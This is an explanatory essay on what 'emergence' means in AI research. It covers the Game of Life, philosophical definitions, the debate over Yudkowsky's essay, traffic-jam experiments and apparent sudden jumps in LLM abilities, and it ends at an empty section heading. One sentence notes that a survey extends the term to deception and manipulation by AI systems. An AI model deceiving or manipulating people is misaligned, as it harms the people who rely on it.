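# Emergence in AI research: what the word means and what it can show

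## What people mean by emergence

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or patterns that its parts lack. Water is wet, for example, though no single water molecule is. Most scientists and philosophers who use the word accept this definition but disagree about what else it implies. Some use it only for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Others use it whenever a few overall quantities describe a system well. A minority use it for properties that even complete knowledge of the parts would not explain.

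Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the word in all these meanings and some new ones. They speak of emergence when a larger language model solves problems that a smaller one could not, when a group of chatbots settles on a shared custom, and when they ask whether a machine could have experiences. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the term to deception and manipulation by AI systems. An explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that journalists and members of the US Congress also use the term, and that confusion about its meaning has often hampered discussion.

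Most of these claims concern large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text. An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction of the next word in a text with the word that actually follows, then shifts the parameters slightly to make the prediction better. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. Nobody types in the fact that apples grow on trees, to take CSET's example. An agent is an LLM set up to act over many steps, with memory, tools such as a web browser, or other agents to interact with.

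### Two levels of description

Every claim of emergence involves two descriptions of one system, a micro-level description of its parts and a macro-level description of the whole. For the air in a room, the micro level lists the position and momentum of each molecule, while the macro level gives pressure, temperature and volume. Coarse-graining replaces many micro-level details with a few macro-level variables, as temperature replaces the motions of the molecules. This loses information, because countless arrangements of molecules share one temperature. It is useful when the remaining information is enough to predict what the air will do next.

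What counts as a part depends on the research question. Researchers who study how an LLM does arithmetic treat its parameters and internal signals as the micro level and its answers as the macro level. Researchers who put a hundred agents in conversation treat each entire model as one part, and their micro level is a record of which agent sent which message. "Arithmetic emerged" and "a norm emerged" therefore refer to different parts and wholes, even when both involve the same LLM.

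### A glider in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is small enough to show both levels in full. The British mathematician John Conway devised it, and it is a game only in name: a person chooses a starting pattern and a fixed rule does the rest. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each of them live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time runs in steps, and at each step all cells change at once:

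- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Any other dead cell stays dead.

The glider is a pattern of five live cells. Its first four steps look like this, with # for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
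. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

Anyone can check the first step by counting live neighbours. The live cell in the top row and the one at the left end of the third row have one each, so they die. The other three live cells have two or three each and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left end of the second row and one in the bottom row, have exactly three and come alive. Three more steps restore the original shape, one row lower and one column further right. After eight steps the glider still exists, though none of the five original cells is live.

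The new property here is motion. No cell in Life moves; each stays where it is and switches between two states. Heading and speed have no meaning for a single cell, but they describe the glider's motion exactly and let us predict its position without computing every step. On an otherwise empty board, the glider will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 cells further right after 4,000 steps. A micro-level description of a 100-by-100 board has 10,000 entries, while a lone glider on that board can be described by its row, column and heading, plus which of its four shapes it has if the exact cells matter.

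The macro-level description of a glider holds only until the glider runs into something, such as an "eater", a pattern that destroys gliders on contact. Within that limit, the description is good enough to build with. Enthusiasts have made glider guns, which send out a new glider at regular intervals, and have combined guns and eaters into the logic gates of a working computer. They plan these machines in terms of gliders and collisions, without having to work out what each cell does.

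### Four definitions applied to the glider

The modern discussion takes its slogan from the title of *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. His main theme was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it. For example, the laws for the atoms in an iron magnet favour no direction, but the magnet is magnetised in a particular direction.

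The glider is loosely similar. Conway's rule treats left and right alike, and up and down alike, but a glider has a heading. However, its five starting cells are already lopsided, whereas a cooling magnet acquires its direction from a state that had none. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, interpret Anderson's "different" more broadly, as the arrival of new macro-level variables with their own rules. The glider qualifies on that reading because its position and heading are new variables that follow the rule "one cell diagonally every four steps."

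The philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a definition of emergence that was free of mystery and that working scientists could use. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the term for a macro-level state P of a system whose parts change according to a rule D, called the microdynamic. P is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. In the Game of Life, the only external condition is the starting pattern. Simulating means applying the rule step by step and looking at the result, so predicting a later state takes more work.

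The movement of a lone glider, the usual example of emergence, is not weakly emergent by this standard. Working through four steps on paper shows that the shape recurs one cell further on, which is enough to derive its whole future. Bedau himself includes the glider among the simple patterns whose later behaviour we can derive this way.

His own examples are less regular. The R pentomino also starts with five live cells, but it grows into a changing mix of blocks, blinking lines and gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. He also considers whether a randomly filled board will soon produce a glider, meaning one that survives for at least twelve steps within the first hundred. On one of the random boards he prints, a glider is leaving the clutter by step 26, while another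 board has none by step 115. Nobody could have told this from the starting boards. So the formation of a glider on a random board is usually weakly emergent, although its travel is not.

Bedau concedes that he has no proof that no shortcut exists for the R pentomino, but he treats the claim as an empirical one with good support. The case is firmer for Life as a whole. Life patterns can form a universal computer, and a known theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no general method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the board will ever settle.

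Another objection, which *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to the philosopher Jessica Wilson, is that a definition based on derivations describes our knowledge, not the world. Bedau had insisted from the start that the definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and that even a being with vastly greater powers of calculation would have to go through the steps. That seems right for Life, where the cells and time steps belong to the system. It is harder to apply to a market or an LLM, where the investigator has some choice about what counts as a part or a step.

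Strong emergence is a much bolder idea, which goes back to British philosophers of the 1920s. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the low level. If such phenomena exist, a complete physics would not account for them, and there would have to be further basic laws connecting the levels. Chalmers uses the glider as a contrasting example, because its pattern follows from the rule and the starting cells alone. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, but other philosophers dispute it.

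*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) takes a different view of Life. Simple macro-level models predicted overall properties of the board once the modelling included fitting to simulation data, while a model built up from the micro level failed significantly. This shows a limit on one way of making predictions, but it doesn't meet Chalmers's standard, because running the rule still yields every macro-level fact about the board.

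Writers define "weak emergence" differently, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent when it is *unexpected* given the low-level principles, so a lone glider is weakly emergent by his definition but not by Bedau's. *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) instead distinguishes weak emergence, which is compatible with the view that everything is physical, from strong emergence, which is not.

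In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, the usual definition of emergence is based on the benefit of coarse-graining, which means describing a system with a few macro-level variables instead of all its parts. Krakauer and colleagues hold that any claim of emergence needs, at a minimum, a small set of these variables that still predicts the system. The variables "screen off" the micro level, meaning that once they are known, further detail about the parts adds nothing essential to the prediction. In their standard example, an engineer predicts a fluid's flow from bulk quantities and ignores the molecules. They add that emergence in this sense does not require an abrupt change.

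*Emergent Properties*, a notebook entry on complexity last revised in July 2025, makes the same idea measurable. One set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set, so that the micro level completely determines the macro level, and if it is also easier to predict, in a sense defined by information theory. The glider meets both conditions because the live cells determine its position and direction, and those three numbers are far easier to predict than 10,000.

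Bedau's definition requires that there be no shortcut from the micro level to the result, while the complexity-science definition from Krakauer and colleagues requires that the macro level supply one. The lone glider meets the complexity-science definition but not Bedau's. As far as anyone knows, the R pentomino meets Bedau's but not the complexity-science one, because its end state has to be found by simulation and nobody has a macro-level description that would have shortened the 1,103 steps.

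Some facts about Life satisfy both definitions. Suppose someone runs thousands of random boards and counts how many produce a glider early on. The proportion is stable, and Bedau treats it as a small law of the system. He sees no way to derive it from the rule except by running boards. Yet anyone who has measured it can predict roughly how many of the next thousand boards will produce a glider, without inspecting any cells. Scientists hope for something close to this when they call the behaviour of a market or an ant colony emergent.

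### What AI researchers mean by the word

AI researchers mostly have none of these definitions in mind. Krakauer and colleagues identify three uses of the word in the literature on LLMs: abilities that improve sharply as models or training data grow, which is roughly how Wei and colleagues defined it in 2022; abilities that nobody explicitly trained the model to have; and internal "world models" that form while a network learns to predict text. Much of this writing emphasizes surprise, which researchers often treat as a criterion by itself. Studies of agent populations also use the word for order that arises without anyone directing it. The evidence needed to refute a claim of emergence depends on which meaning the researcher intends.

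| Sense | What the writer claims | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden with scale | Performance stays near zero or chance in smaller models and jumps at some size | Models of intermediate size, or a score that gives partial credit, show a gradual rise |
| Not trained for | The ability was no target of training | The training data or later tuning contain the task, or close copies of it |
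| Unexpected | Informed people did not foresee the ability | Someone put a forecast of it on record beforehand |
| New internal structure | The network computes with a few variables of its own, and these drive the behaviour | Altering those variables leaves the behaviour unchanged, or a patchwork of separate shortcuts explains it |
| Order without a central planner | Agents reach a shared pattern through their dealings with one another | A prompt, a script or a person supplied the pattern, or it appears equally among agents that never interact |

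"Not trained for" is the vaguest of these meanings. CSET points out that people design only a neural network's simple structure and its training algorithm. Every ability the network ends up with is therefore emergent in the older, complex-systems sense, so the word doesn't distinguish some abilities from others. Writers who use it to make that distinction usually mean that the developers weren't aiming for the ability.

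Chalmers tried out a definition of this kind in notes from 1990, which he attached to his later paper. Under this definition, emergence occurs when a designed system has interesting properties that its designer's goals did not include. One of his examples, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is a shared computer that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although that number appears nowhere in its design. A conventional program that does what its programmer wrote it to do would not count.

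Applying this definition to an LLM requires deciding what the goal was. LLMs are trained to predict the next word of human text, which is full of sums, legal arguments and chess games, so training pushes them to do sums from the beginning, whether or not anyone intended it. Krakauer and colleagues therefore argue that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language already contains. They contrast LLMs with quartz, which produces a voltage when squeezed. This property comes from the way silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and no design, learning or selection aimed at it.

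### How the senses come apart

Simple cases show that surprise, sudden onset and reorganisation inside the network can each occur without the others. Writers often conflate these senses of emergence, as though an ability that surprised people must also be sudden and reflect some reorganisation.

The pressure and temperature of a gas are a clear case of emergence under the complexity-science definition, but not under the two most popular definitions in AI, which are based on suddenness and surprise. Pressure and temperature belong to no single molecule, and they give one of the best macro-level descriptions in science. But they change smoothly as gas is added or gently heated, and, as *Emergent Properties* notes, physicists can explain them entirely from the molecules and predict them well in advance.

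A behaviour can also surprise testers without needing a new macro-level description. For example, an LLM might answer an obscure exam question that its testers expected it to fail, and they might later find the question and its answer in the training data. Recall of the stored answer would then explain the behaviour.

Suddenness can be just as uninformative. Krakauer and colleagues imagine a program that works only once its last component is in place. Its performance then jumps from complete failure to complete success, simply because the program is finished. Order without a planner need not be surprising either. Traders in a market, for example, arrive at a price that none of them set, though they all expected there to be one.

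McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, comes to a similar view after surveying examples from physics, biology, economics and computer science. He takes novelty, a property of the whole that the parts lack, as the defining feature. Unpredictability, discontinuity and self-organisation often accompany it, but he thinks nobody has shown that any of them is necessary or sufficient for it.

### Claims about the observer and claims about the system

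Distinguishing claims about observers, such as "nobody foresaw it", from claims about the system, such as "it has this structure", clears up much of the confusion about emergence. McKenzie makes a related distinction between what happens in the system under study and what happens in the investigators' brains. He lists unpredictability among the subjective characteristics of emergence and discontinuity among the objective ones.

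Richard Guy, a mathematician working with Conway's group, found the glider in 1969 while the group was tracing the R pentomino by hand. Nobody had planned or expected it. Introductions to the game now include it, and it surprises only newcomers. The pattern and the rule have not changed since 1969, so the surprise cannot have been a property of either. In his 1990 notes, Chalmers accepted this consequence for emergence in general. He called emergence "a psychological property" that depends partly on how interesting an observer finds the result and how hard it is for that observer to deduce. Bedau's definition, by contrast, would apply to the R pentomino even if nobody had ever looked at one.

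A claim about observers needs a named group, a date and an account of what the group knew. Calling a property "unpredictable" without these details is usually too strong. *Emergent Properties* points out that people can know only that they cannot predict a property with their present abilities, not that it is unpredictable outright. Better theory or a few more data points may remove the surprise without changing the system. A claim about the system needs measurements of the system. If the claim concerns causes, it also needs intervention, which means changing one part while holding the rest fixed to see whether the behaviour changes. In the Game of Life, a researcher can do this in seconds by deleting one cell of a glider, running the rule and checking whether anything still travels.

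Whether people anticipated an ability still matters in practice, because a dangerous ability is harder to guard against when nobody expected it. CSET gives this as a main reason why researchers and policymakers took up the subject. The mistake is to draw conclusions about the machine from people's surprise. CSET quotes a voiceover from the American television programme *60 Minutes*, which said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". A record of forecasts could confirm that the skills were unexpected, but failed expectations are no evidence that the systems taught themselves, and CSET notes that no scientific definition of emergence ever included self-teaching.

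## Whether calling something emergent explains it

A claim that something is emergent can be true without explaining how it works. The best-known statement of this complaint is *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of AI. Readers have disputed it for years, mostly on the discussion site LessWrong, and they make a good case for keeping the word.

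### The argument against the word

Yudkowsky thinks "emergence" has the same flaw as two failed theories. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that fuel supposedly gave off, and vitalists explained living things by a life force.

He starts from a common definition of emergent behaviour as high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Taken literally, this covers everything larger than a quark, one of the smallest known particles. In his view, calling a market crash emergent therefore explains no more than saying it isn't a quark. The word applies equally to a quiet day's trading, so it can't explain why the market crashed.

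Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can therefore make no new prediction about how real minds behave. The hypothesis has no "moving parts", meaning no detailed model that a person could adjust to predict what would happen in other circumstances. It still feels like an answer, so people stop asking, and Yudkowsky calls emergence "the junk food of curiosity". He adds that people who offer it as an answer admit they don't know the internals, and are proud of it.

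He suggests two exercises. The first is to delete the word "emergent", so that "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". The second is to replace it with "magical". In both cases, he thinks the new sentence fits the same set of outcomes as the old one.

Yudkowsky accepts "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model that people can judge on its merits. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, according to general relativity, and chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics. In both sentences, the explanation comes from the named theory rather than from the word "arises".

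The deletion exercise gives a different result when the writer has defined "emergent." If the word means that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger, deleting it from "arithmetic is an emergent ability of LLMs" removes the claim that smaller models lack the ability. That claim describes the scale at which the ability appears, but it doesn't explain how a network adds two numbers.

### What the word can exclude

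Many of the essay's first readers replied that they had never taken emergence for an explanation. They used the word to indicate one class of explanations and rule out others. If the order in a society is emergent, no commander imposes it, and if prices are emergent, no planner sets them. People once thought that the queen ran the beehive, and calling the hive's behaviour emergent denies that. Likewise, "intelligence is emergent" can mean that intelligence needs no designer.

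This is a good reply because each of these claims could be false. For example, somebody might find the planner. But ruling out a controller leaves many possibilities open, since a market and a beehive both lack one and work in quite different ways.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (DragonGod, 2017), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, compares "emergent" with "recursive". A recursive algorithm solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Quicksort sorts a list by splitting it into low and high values, then sorting each part the same way. Knowing that quicksort is recursive narrows the search for the algorithm, though it isn't enough to write it. DragonGod argues that "consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" also narrows the search for an explanation, by directing attention to the interactions among neurons. It also predicts that no single neuron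 is conscious to any degree.

That prediction isn't trivial, since some philosophers believe that even very simple things have a trace of experience, but it concerns only the parts. We can't use it to work out which brains are conscious, or when a patient under anaesthetic loses consciousness. The word "recursive" is more useful because it has consequences for the whole program. A programmer who hears it knows, for instance, that the algorithm needs a case simple enough to solve directly, or it will never stop.

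DragonGod also rejects the claim that emergence covers everything above the quark. DragonGod's definition requires that the parts lack the property completely, so mass is not emergent, because elementary particles have it. A commenter on the post answered that *weighing more than a kilogram* would still be emergent, because a brain does and no neuron does. The ability to run Microsoft Windows would be emergent as well, since no component of a computer can do it alone. Another commenter proposed repairing the definition to count a property as emergent only if it isn't even defined for the parts. The first commenter replied that this depends on where one chooses to define the property. We can ask whether a neuron is conscious and answer no, whereas an electron arguably has no definite size, which would make size emergent.

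The complexity-science definition is less vulnerable to the quark objection, because it requires macro-level variables that help predict the system. The number of live cells in the odd-numbered columns of a Life board is a property of the whole board, but it does little to predict what the board will do next, so it would not qualify.

One reader offered the magnetism of iron and superconductivity as perfect examples of emergence. Superconductivity is the ability of some materials to carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough. Yudkowsky objected that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too. If a word applies equally to a property and to its absence, we can't use it to tell which of them a material has. Another commenter, Perplexed, denied that the word applies to both. A lump of material that does not superconduct is made of smaller pieces that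 do not superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared in the lump.

Yudkowsky and Perplexed may have been using "non-superconductivity" differently. If it means ordinary conduction, Yudkowsky has a point, because ordinary resistance also comes from the way electrons and atoms interact. If it means only that superconductivity is absent, Perplexed is right that the whole has gained no new property. A third commenter noted that a small piece of a superconductor also superconducts, and that the question makes no sense for one atom, since no current flows through a single atom in the relevant sense. This makes it harder to say what the "parts" are, but it doesn't make the mere absence of superconductivity emergent, as Yudkowsky's objection requires. Even so, someone who knows that superconductivity is emergent doesn't thereby know which metals superconduct or at what temperature.

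Other defenders want to measure degrees of emergence. Under a 2025 proposal, a system is emergent when it matches a large-scale pattern more closely than it matches its own ingredients. Eyes have evolved separately many times from different cells, and foraging slime moulds grow networks that resemble the Tokyo rail map. When different ingredients repeatedly produce the same form, the large-scale description probably captures something real. But the proposal gives no unit or procedure for measuring the match. The information-theoretic definition in *Emergent Properties* is closer to a real measure, since it compares how easy two sets of variables are to predict. Even a perfect measure would show only that a system is emergent, without explaining why.

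### A different meaning from each defender

In 2009, Yudkowsky replied to the programmer Eric Raymond, who took "intelligence is emergent" to mean that intelligence could not be explained in terms of neurons and groups of neurons alone. Yudkowsky wrote that people kept telling him emergence had a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. A commenter quotes his reply under *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*.

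DragonGod said this was equivalent to the definition in the 2017 post, but a traffic jam shows that the two differ. No single car contains a jam, so a jam is emergent by DragonGod's definition. However, a model whose only units are cars can explain it, so it is not emergent by Raymond's standard.

The rejoinder is a good reason to ask any writer who uses the word to define it, but not to think that every definition is empty. People also disagree about what "intelligence" means, and few conclude that we should drop the word.

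In *A better way of thinking about emergence*, the physicist Petter Holme (2023) proposes that "emergence" should refer to explanations of the macro level by the micro level, and "causation" to explanations that stay at one level. His example is the computer models that explain the swirling flocks of starlings. These models include both the birds' behaviour and the flock's motion and changing density, and he asks what more anyone could demand of an explanation. He also suggests replacing "emergence" with "causality" in a rapturous sentence about the wonder of emergence. The sentence then sounds silly, he thinks, because anything profound lies in the particular mechanism.

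Of these replies, only Holme's ties the word to explanation, and it requires the mechanism to be given first. Saying that the flock's motion has an emergent explanation, without giving the model, would be like saying that a fire had a cause without naming it. The other replies defend emergence as a classification. They show that the word can rule out a controller, a designer or a property of the parts, which is more than Yudkowsky allowed, but they don't answer his complaint about explanation. Perplexed also claims that hardly anyone outside philosophy uses the word as an explanation, but that would mean only that the essay's criticism applies to few people.

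### A jam without a bottleneck

Traffic jams show how much an explanation adds to calling them emergent. Some traffic engineers have held that every jam has a bottleneck, such as a crash, a merge or roadworks, and that "phantom" jams are those whose bottleneck nobody looked far enough to find. In the 1990s some physicists began to argue that dense traffic could jam without any bottleneck. In that dispute, "the jam is emergent" was a substantive claim that could have turned out to be false.

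In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues published a direct test. They put 22 cars on a 230-metre single-lane circuit and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a report in the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave began to travel backwards around the circuit, forcing some cars almost to a stop while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the jam appeared after about ten minutes.

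The circuit had no merge, junction or crash, so the result supports the claim that a jam can form without a bottleneck. But we can't predict whether 15 cars would also have jammed, or how fast the wave should move, just by calling the jam "emergent"; we need a model for that.

Car-following models assume that each driver responds only to the car ahead, as Nakanishi, in *Traffic Models and a Solvable Difference-Differential Equation*, explains. One of them, the optimal velocity model, came from a group of particle theorists in 1994. Each driver has a preferred speed V, which depends on the headway *h*, the distance to the car in front. The driver speeds up or slows down towards it:

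```
acceleration = a × (V(h) − current speed)
```

The number *a* measures how quickly drivers adjust. V is low when cars are close together, rises steeply at medium distances and levels off once the road ahead is clear enough to drive at full speed.

If all the cars are evenly spaced and moving at their preferred speed, nobody accelerates, and smooth flow could in principle last for ever. Now suppose one driver brakes slightly. The driver behind has less headway and wants to go slower, but changing speed takes time and the gap keeps closing. That driver may end up slowing more than the first one did, and the next driver more again. For a long line of cars, the mathematics gives an exact condition. A small disturbance grows when

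```
slope of V at the current headway > a / 2
```

and dies away when the slope is smaller.

If *a* is 1 per second, for example, the threshold slope is 0.5. If an extra metre of headway makes drivers want to go 0.6 metres per second faster, a touch of the brakes grows into a jam. If they want to go only 0.4 metres per second faster, the disturbance fades. On a nearly empty road, an extra metre makes almost no difference to the speed drivers want, so the slope is close to zero and traffic stays smooth. Adding cars shortens the headways until drivers reach the steep part of the curve. The model therefore predicts a critical density, which depends on how people drive.

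It also explains the wave's direction. Cars leave a jam at its front and join it at the back, so the jam moves backwards even though every car in it moves forwards. If the front bumpers of queued cars are six metres apart and each car pulls away about a second after the one ahead, the front of the jam moves back at six metres per second, or roughly 20 km/h.

A model can also provide evidence against a plausible explanation, such as the idea that slow reactions cause traffic jams. In *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, Bando, Hasebe and colleagues added a reaction delay to the model and found that a small one had almost no effect. Jams in this model come from the time that cars take to change speed, even if drivers respond at once. Real drivers might differ, but this is a specific claim that someone could check.

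Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, tested the prediction about density by varying the number of cars on a 314-metre circuit from 10 to 40. Students drove identical cars round the circuit, set up in the Nagoya Dome in December 2009, while a laser scanner at the centre tracked every car.

Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams appeared with 28 or more, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. With 28 and 30 cars, the team found both free and jammed flow at each density, which suggests that smooth traffic can persist for a while where a jam is also possible. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved backwards at about 20 km/h, much like jams on real expressways.

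Jams began in the stadium at 80 to 90 cars per kilometre. That range corresponds to 18 to 21 cars on Sugiyama's 230-metre circuit, so his 22 were just over the limit. On an expressway where free traffic moves at 120 km/h, jams begin at about 25 cars per kilometre. Free traffic in the stadium moved at about 40 km/h, and a car going three times as fast needs about three times the headway, so the expressway figure corresponds to about 75 cars per kilometre at stadium speeds. Tadaki and colleagues consider this consistent with the measured 80 to 90.

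On the first day of the experiment, the variation in speed did not increase with density, even with as many as 40 cars on the circuit. The researchers attributed this to extremely cautious driving and used only the warm-up sessions from that day in the rest of their analysis. Excluding data after seeing them weakens the test. However, the model allows for such a result, because cautious drivers may have a flatter V, and then it takes more cars to start a jam, if one forms at all. Measuring how strongly cautious drivers respond to a change in headway could test this explanation.

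### Changing one driver

If a jam grows because of how each driver responds to the car ahead, changing one driver's response might be enough to stop it. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round in the United States. One car could switch from human to automatic speed control, though a person always steered. The researchers told the other drivers to behave as if in rush hour and to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth out the traffic themselves.

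Waves formed in every experiment, and the researchers let the unsteady traffic continue for at least 45 seconds before they intervened. The special car then tried to drive at roughly the average speed of the traffic, instead of speeding up to the car ahead and then braking. Over a full cycle of stopping and starting, it covered the same distance in the same time as before, but with less acceleration and braking. The drivers behind it had less to react to, and the wave died down. Fuel consumption was up to 40 per cent lower than during the wave, and the number of cars passing a given point rose by up to 15 per cent.

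Stern and colleagues did this in three ways. In one experiment, an algorithm held a target speed that an outside observer had chosen, and in another, a trained human driver did the same. In the third, an algorithm estimated the average from the car's own recent speed. The human driver's success shows that the cure was the way the car was driven, which does not require a computer.

The track, the cars and the other drivers stayed the same throughout each run, so this is strong evidence that the wave depends on how individual drivers respond. A single run would not have been enough, because jams sometimes clear by themselves. In one Nagoya session, with 34 cars, slow clusters appeared and disappeared without intervention. But waves are much less likely to have faded by chance three times, each time just after the special car changed its driving.

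Explaining the jam doesn't make it less emergent. The wave still travels backwards through cars that are all moving forwards, and no single car has that property. But a traffic engineer who knew only that the jam was emergent would not know how many cars the road could take, or what to tell the one driver who could help.

The ring is simpler than a real road. Nobody can change lanes to fill the gap in front of the controlled car, and the instruction to close gaps probably made waves more likely. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the idea on the I-24 motorway near Nashville, as part of a test involving 100 automated vehicles. A single controlled vehicle in one of four lanes reduced the swings in speed, according to a monitoring system that tracked all the traffic. The evidence is weaker than on the ring, since nobody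 could run the same morning's traffic again without that vehicle, but the effect was in the direction expected from the ring experiments.

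## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Researchers often call abilities that appear only in larger LLMs unpredictable. This can mean that nobody predicted them, that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models, or that nobody could have predicted them from any evidence at all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* refers both to the "inherent unpredictability" of such behaviour and to the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models, but these are different claims.

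A failed extrapolation may show only that the forecaster was measuring the wrong thing. If someone leaves a bath running and watches only the bathroom floor, they will see it stay dry for twenty minutes and then get wet, and they couldn't have predicted the flood from the floor alone. Anyone who had measured the water level twice could have predicted roughly when the bath would overflow.

### The 2022 definition

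In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

The standard example of a sudden jump in ability is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of LLMs that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. These models are long obsolete, but people still argue about what that jump shows.

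Ganguli and colleagues contrast these sudden jumps in ability with the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05. As models grow, the average loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Developers could therefore forecast a new model's loss before training it, without knowing whether the model would be able to add. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

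In some cases, good evidence shows that experts failed to foresee an ability. The Word in Context test checks whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed, so making the model bigger was enough, as Wei and colleagues point out.

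However, the size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. A claim such as "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" therefore applies to one family of models.

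The definition also has a logical gap, because an ability can be absent from every small model by one score while another score shows it developing. Wei and colleagues had some evidence of this from six BIG-Bench tasks, where small models gave steadily higher probabilities to the correct answers as model size increased, even though their accuracy stayed close to chance. They acknowledged that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best part of the explanation. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and they could not tell from the loss at what size a jump would come.

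### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out how large this effect could be. They start from a smooth scaling law and derive what two different scores would show. Let N be the number of parameters, and let c and α be constants, with α below zero so that the loss falls as N grows. For an answer of L tokens:

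```
loss per token             =  (N / c)^α
p, chance a token is right =  exp(−loss)
chance all L are right     ≈  p^L
expected wrong tokens      ≈  L × (1 − p)
```

The third line follows because the chances of independent events multiply. With answers of ten tokens, three models of increasing size might give these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
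|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

When a researcher gives credit only for perfect answers, the smallest model scores almost zero, and scores then jump as the models grow. Counting the wrong tokens in those same answers shows the average number of errors falling from five to two to a half.

The formula can also estimate per-token accuracy from GPT-3's addition scores. If every answer had three tokens, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent on whole sums would correspond to per-token accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. After 13 billion parameters, whole-sum accuracy rises about three times as fast per doubling of model size as it did before, while per-token accuracy rises somewhat more slowly than it did before. This is only an illustration, because GPT-3 doesn't always split numbers into single digits.

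Schaeffer and colleagues identify two further causes of apparent jumps. One is testing with too few questions. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it looks as though it can't do the task. The other is testing too few large models. The GPT-3 figures include no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from them how steeply performance rose between those sizes.

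The derivation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong. If errors always occurred together, so that an answer was either perfect or entirely wrong, a model with p = 0.5 would get half its answers right instead of one in a thousand. The formula shows how a smooth improvement can produce an apparent jump, but whether it did so in a particular case has to be tested by experiment.

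### Tests on real models

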